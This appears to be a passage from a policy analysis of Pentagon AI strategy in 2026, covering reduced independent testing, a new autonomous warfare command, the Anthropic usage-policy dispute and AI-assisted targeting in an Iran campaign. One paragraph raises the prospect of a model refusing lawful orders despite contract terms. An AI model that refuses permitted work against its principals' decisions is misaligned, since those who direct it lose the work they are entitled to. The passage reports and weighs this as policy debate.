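Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless. Two other Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, asked Hegseth to justify it in August 2026. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, they also objected that he had classified the office's weapons reports, which used to be public. Secrecy is defensible because a list of a missile's faults is useful to an enemy, but soldiers, journalists and most of the public can no longer check whether the department fielded a weapon against its testers' advice.

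The services' own test organisations run most of the trials, so halving this office did not halve the amount of testing. The central office approves the services' test plans for major programmes and judges the results, and the department now has fewer people who can tell a service that its test was too easy. If all 46 of the office's staff worked only on AI, each would have six or seven of the department's 300 or more AI projects, but they also have to oversee tests of ships, aircraft and missiles.

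The cut came eight months before Hegseth called for new models within 30 days. Each part of the policy makes some sense alone, but the parts work poorly together. Faster updates require more testing, or at least more automated testing, and fielding systems by default makes it more important to find the bad ones early.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command for drones and robots that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 raises the same question of who does the testing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". It also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That is a strong reason to want more drones, but it doesn't show that these drones choose their own targets.

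Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, which aims to set up the command by October 2027. In a letter of 19 October they promised that "evidence will decide outcomes", and that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the department expands or cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

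According to *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a law-firm guide in the National Law Review, two bodies will probably share the testing. The office that manages unmanned systems would handle tests during development, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The House had no matching provision when the guide was published.

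Under either plan, an organisation whose purpose is to put drones into service would judge whether they are ready. Combining the jobs has advantages, because testers who work with the troops hear about problems within days. It also recreates the conflict of interest that led Congress to set up an independent test office. An independent tester could still join the task force's trials without running them, but the plans described so far don't make clear whether one will.

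Combat also reveals some faults more readily than others. American submarines fired hundreds of faulty torpedoes before anyone established what was wrong. Faults in modern drones should be easier to diagnose, since many drones send back video until they strike. But a drone sends back nothing once enemy jamming cuts its link, which is the failure its designers most need to understand.

The project is moving quickly. Vincent reports that West and Strasiser plan to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president a nominee to lead it by 7 January. They say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

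### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic is about a different barrier, company usage policies. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to use models free from policies that limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude.

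The department argues that elected leaders, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company does not answer to voters. A supplier that can forbid a use might do so in the middle of a war, or in a situation nobody foresaw when they signed the contract. Pentagon officials also said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and that the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans.

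Anthropic replied that today's models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person involved, and that the law did not yet address what AI makes possible. An agency can lawfully buy records of where Americans go and what they read online, and a model could combine those scattered records into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic's supporters add that a company is free to decide what it sells and on what terms. They also ask why the department would refuse to rule out these uses if it had no plans for them. The department answers that the precedent matters more than the two uses.

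The dispute is mainly about who may restrict a system, rather than whether it works. If the commander's supplier forbids her to order strikes from the system's ranking, and she has already forbidden it herself, her staff behave the same way under either rule, and the only difference is who can lift it. Permission for any lawful use is also not evidence that a model is good enough for that use. Anthropic's point about autonomous weapons is the exception, because it is a claim about reliability, which the two sides could in principle have tested.

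Changing a contract may not remove every restriction, because developers also train models to refuse some requests. A model might refuse a lawful order whatever the contract says. Retraining the model to remove those refusals may change its behaviour in other ways, so testers would need to check the new version.

In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. On 26 March a federal judge in California found that Anthropic was likely to succeed and suspended the measures challenged in her court while the case continued. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under another law. Neither early ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully, and neither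 required the department to keep buying Claude.

NSPM-11 has made the government's position clearer for other suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year for needs such as current operations or testing. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Congress should set the limits on national security uses of AI. That would answer the department's objection to private companies making the rules and give Anthropic's concerns more lasting protection than a contract can.

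### The July deadline and the Iran campaign

Hegseth's strategy named seven "pace-setting projects" and required each to hold its first demonstration with its intended users within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed that deadline.

This judgement may be a little harsh on some of the projects. Large numbers of staff were already using GenAI.mil, one of the seven, but Hegseth had announced it in December 2025, before he wrote the strategy, so it is poor evidence that the strategy sped anything up. The department unveiled the second project, Agent Network, on 25 June, two weeks before its demonstration was due. In MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised speed and accountability, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

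Defenders of the strategy can reply that a missed target may still produce faster work than no target. Critics see the delay as a sign that rules were not the main obstacle. Kane and Chaudhry, who supported removing many of the rules, complain that the department did not build the capacity to evaluate the systems it then let in. On 1 May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, and they say it has not expanded its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

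The war against Iran tested the policy more severely than any demonstration. The campaign began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth ordered the removal of Claude, but the department kept using the model. Claude helped to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, which they say was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

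A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but officers could have had longer for each because many people can work in parallel. Twenty teams sharing the work around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target. That may be enough to check a known missile site but far too little for a house in a town. These totals don't show how carefully people checked the targets.

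The figures also measure speed, not accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't an error rate for targeting. The benchmark dates from 2025 and asks models to answer from memory, while targeting software gives the model intelligence reports, and officers can check its output against them.

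Defenders argue that speed saves lives, because a launcher destroyed in the first hours cannot fire on the second day. To weigh that against the mistakes, an investigator would need to know how many proposed targets officers rejected, how many strikes hit something other than the intended target, and how often the same officers made such mistakes without the software. Even an error rate of 1 in 100 would mean about 130 wrong strikes among the campaign's 13,000. If an independent team checked 299 strikes chosen at random and found no wrong target, it could rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence.
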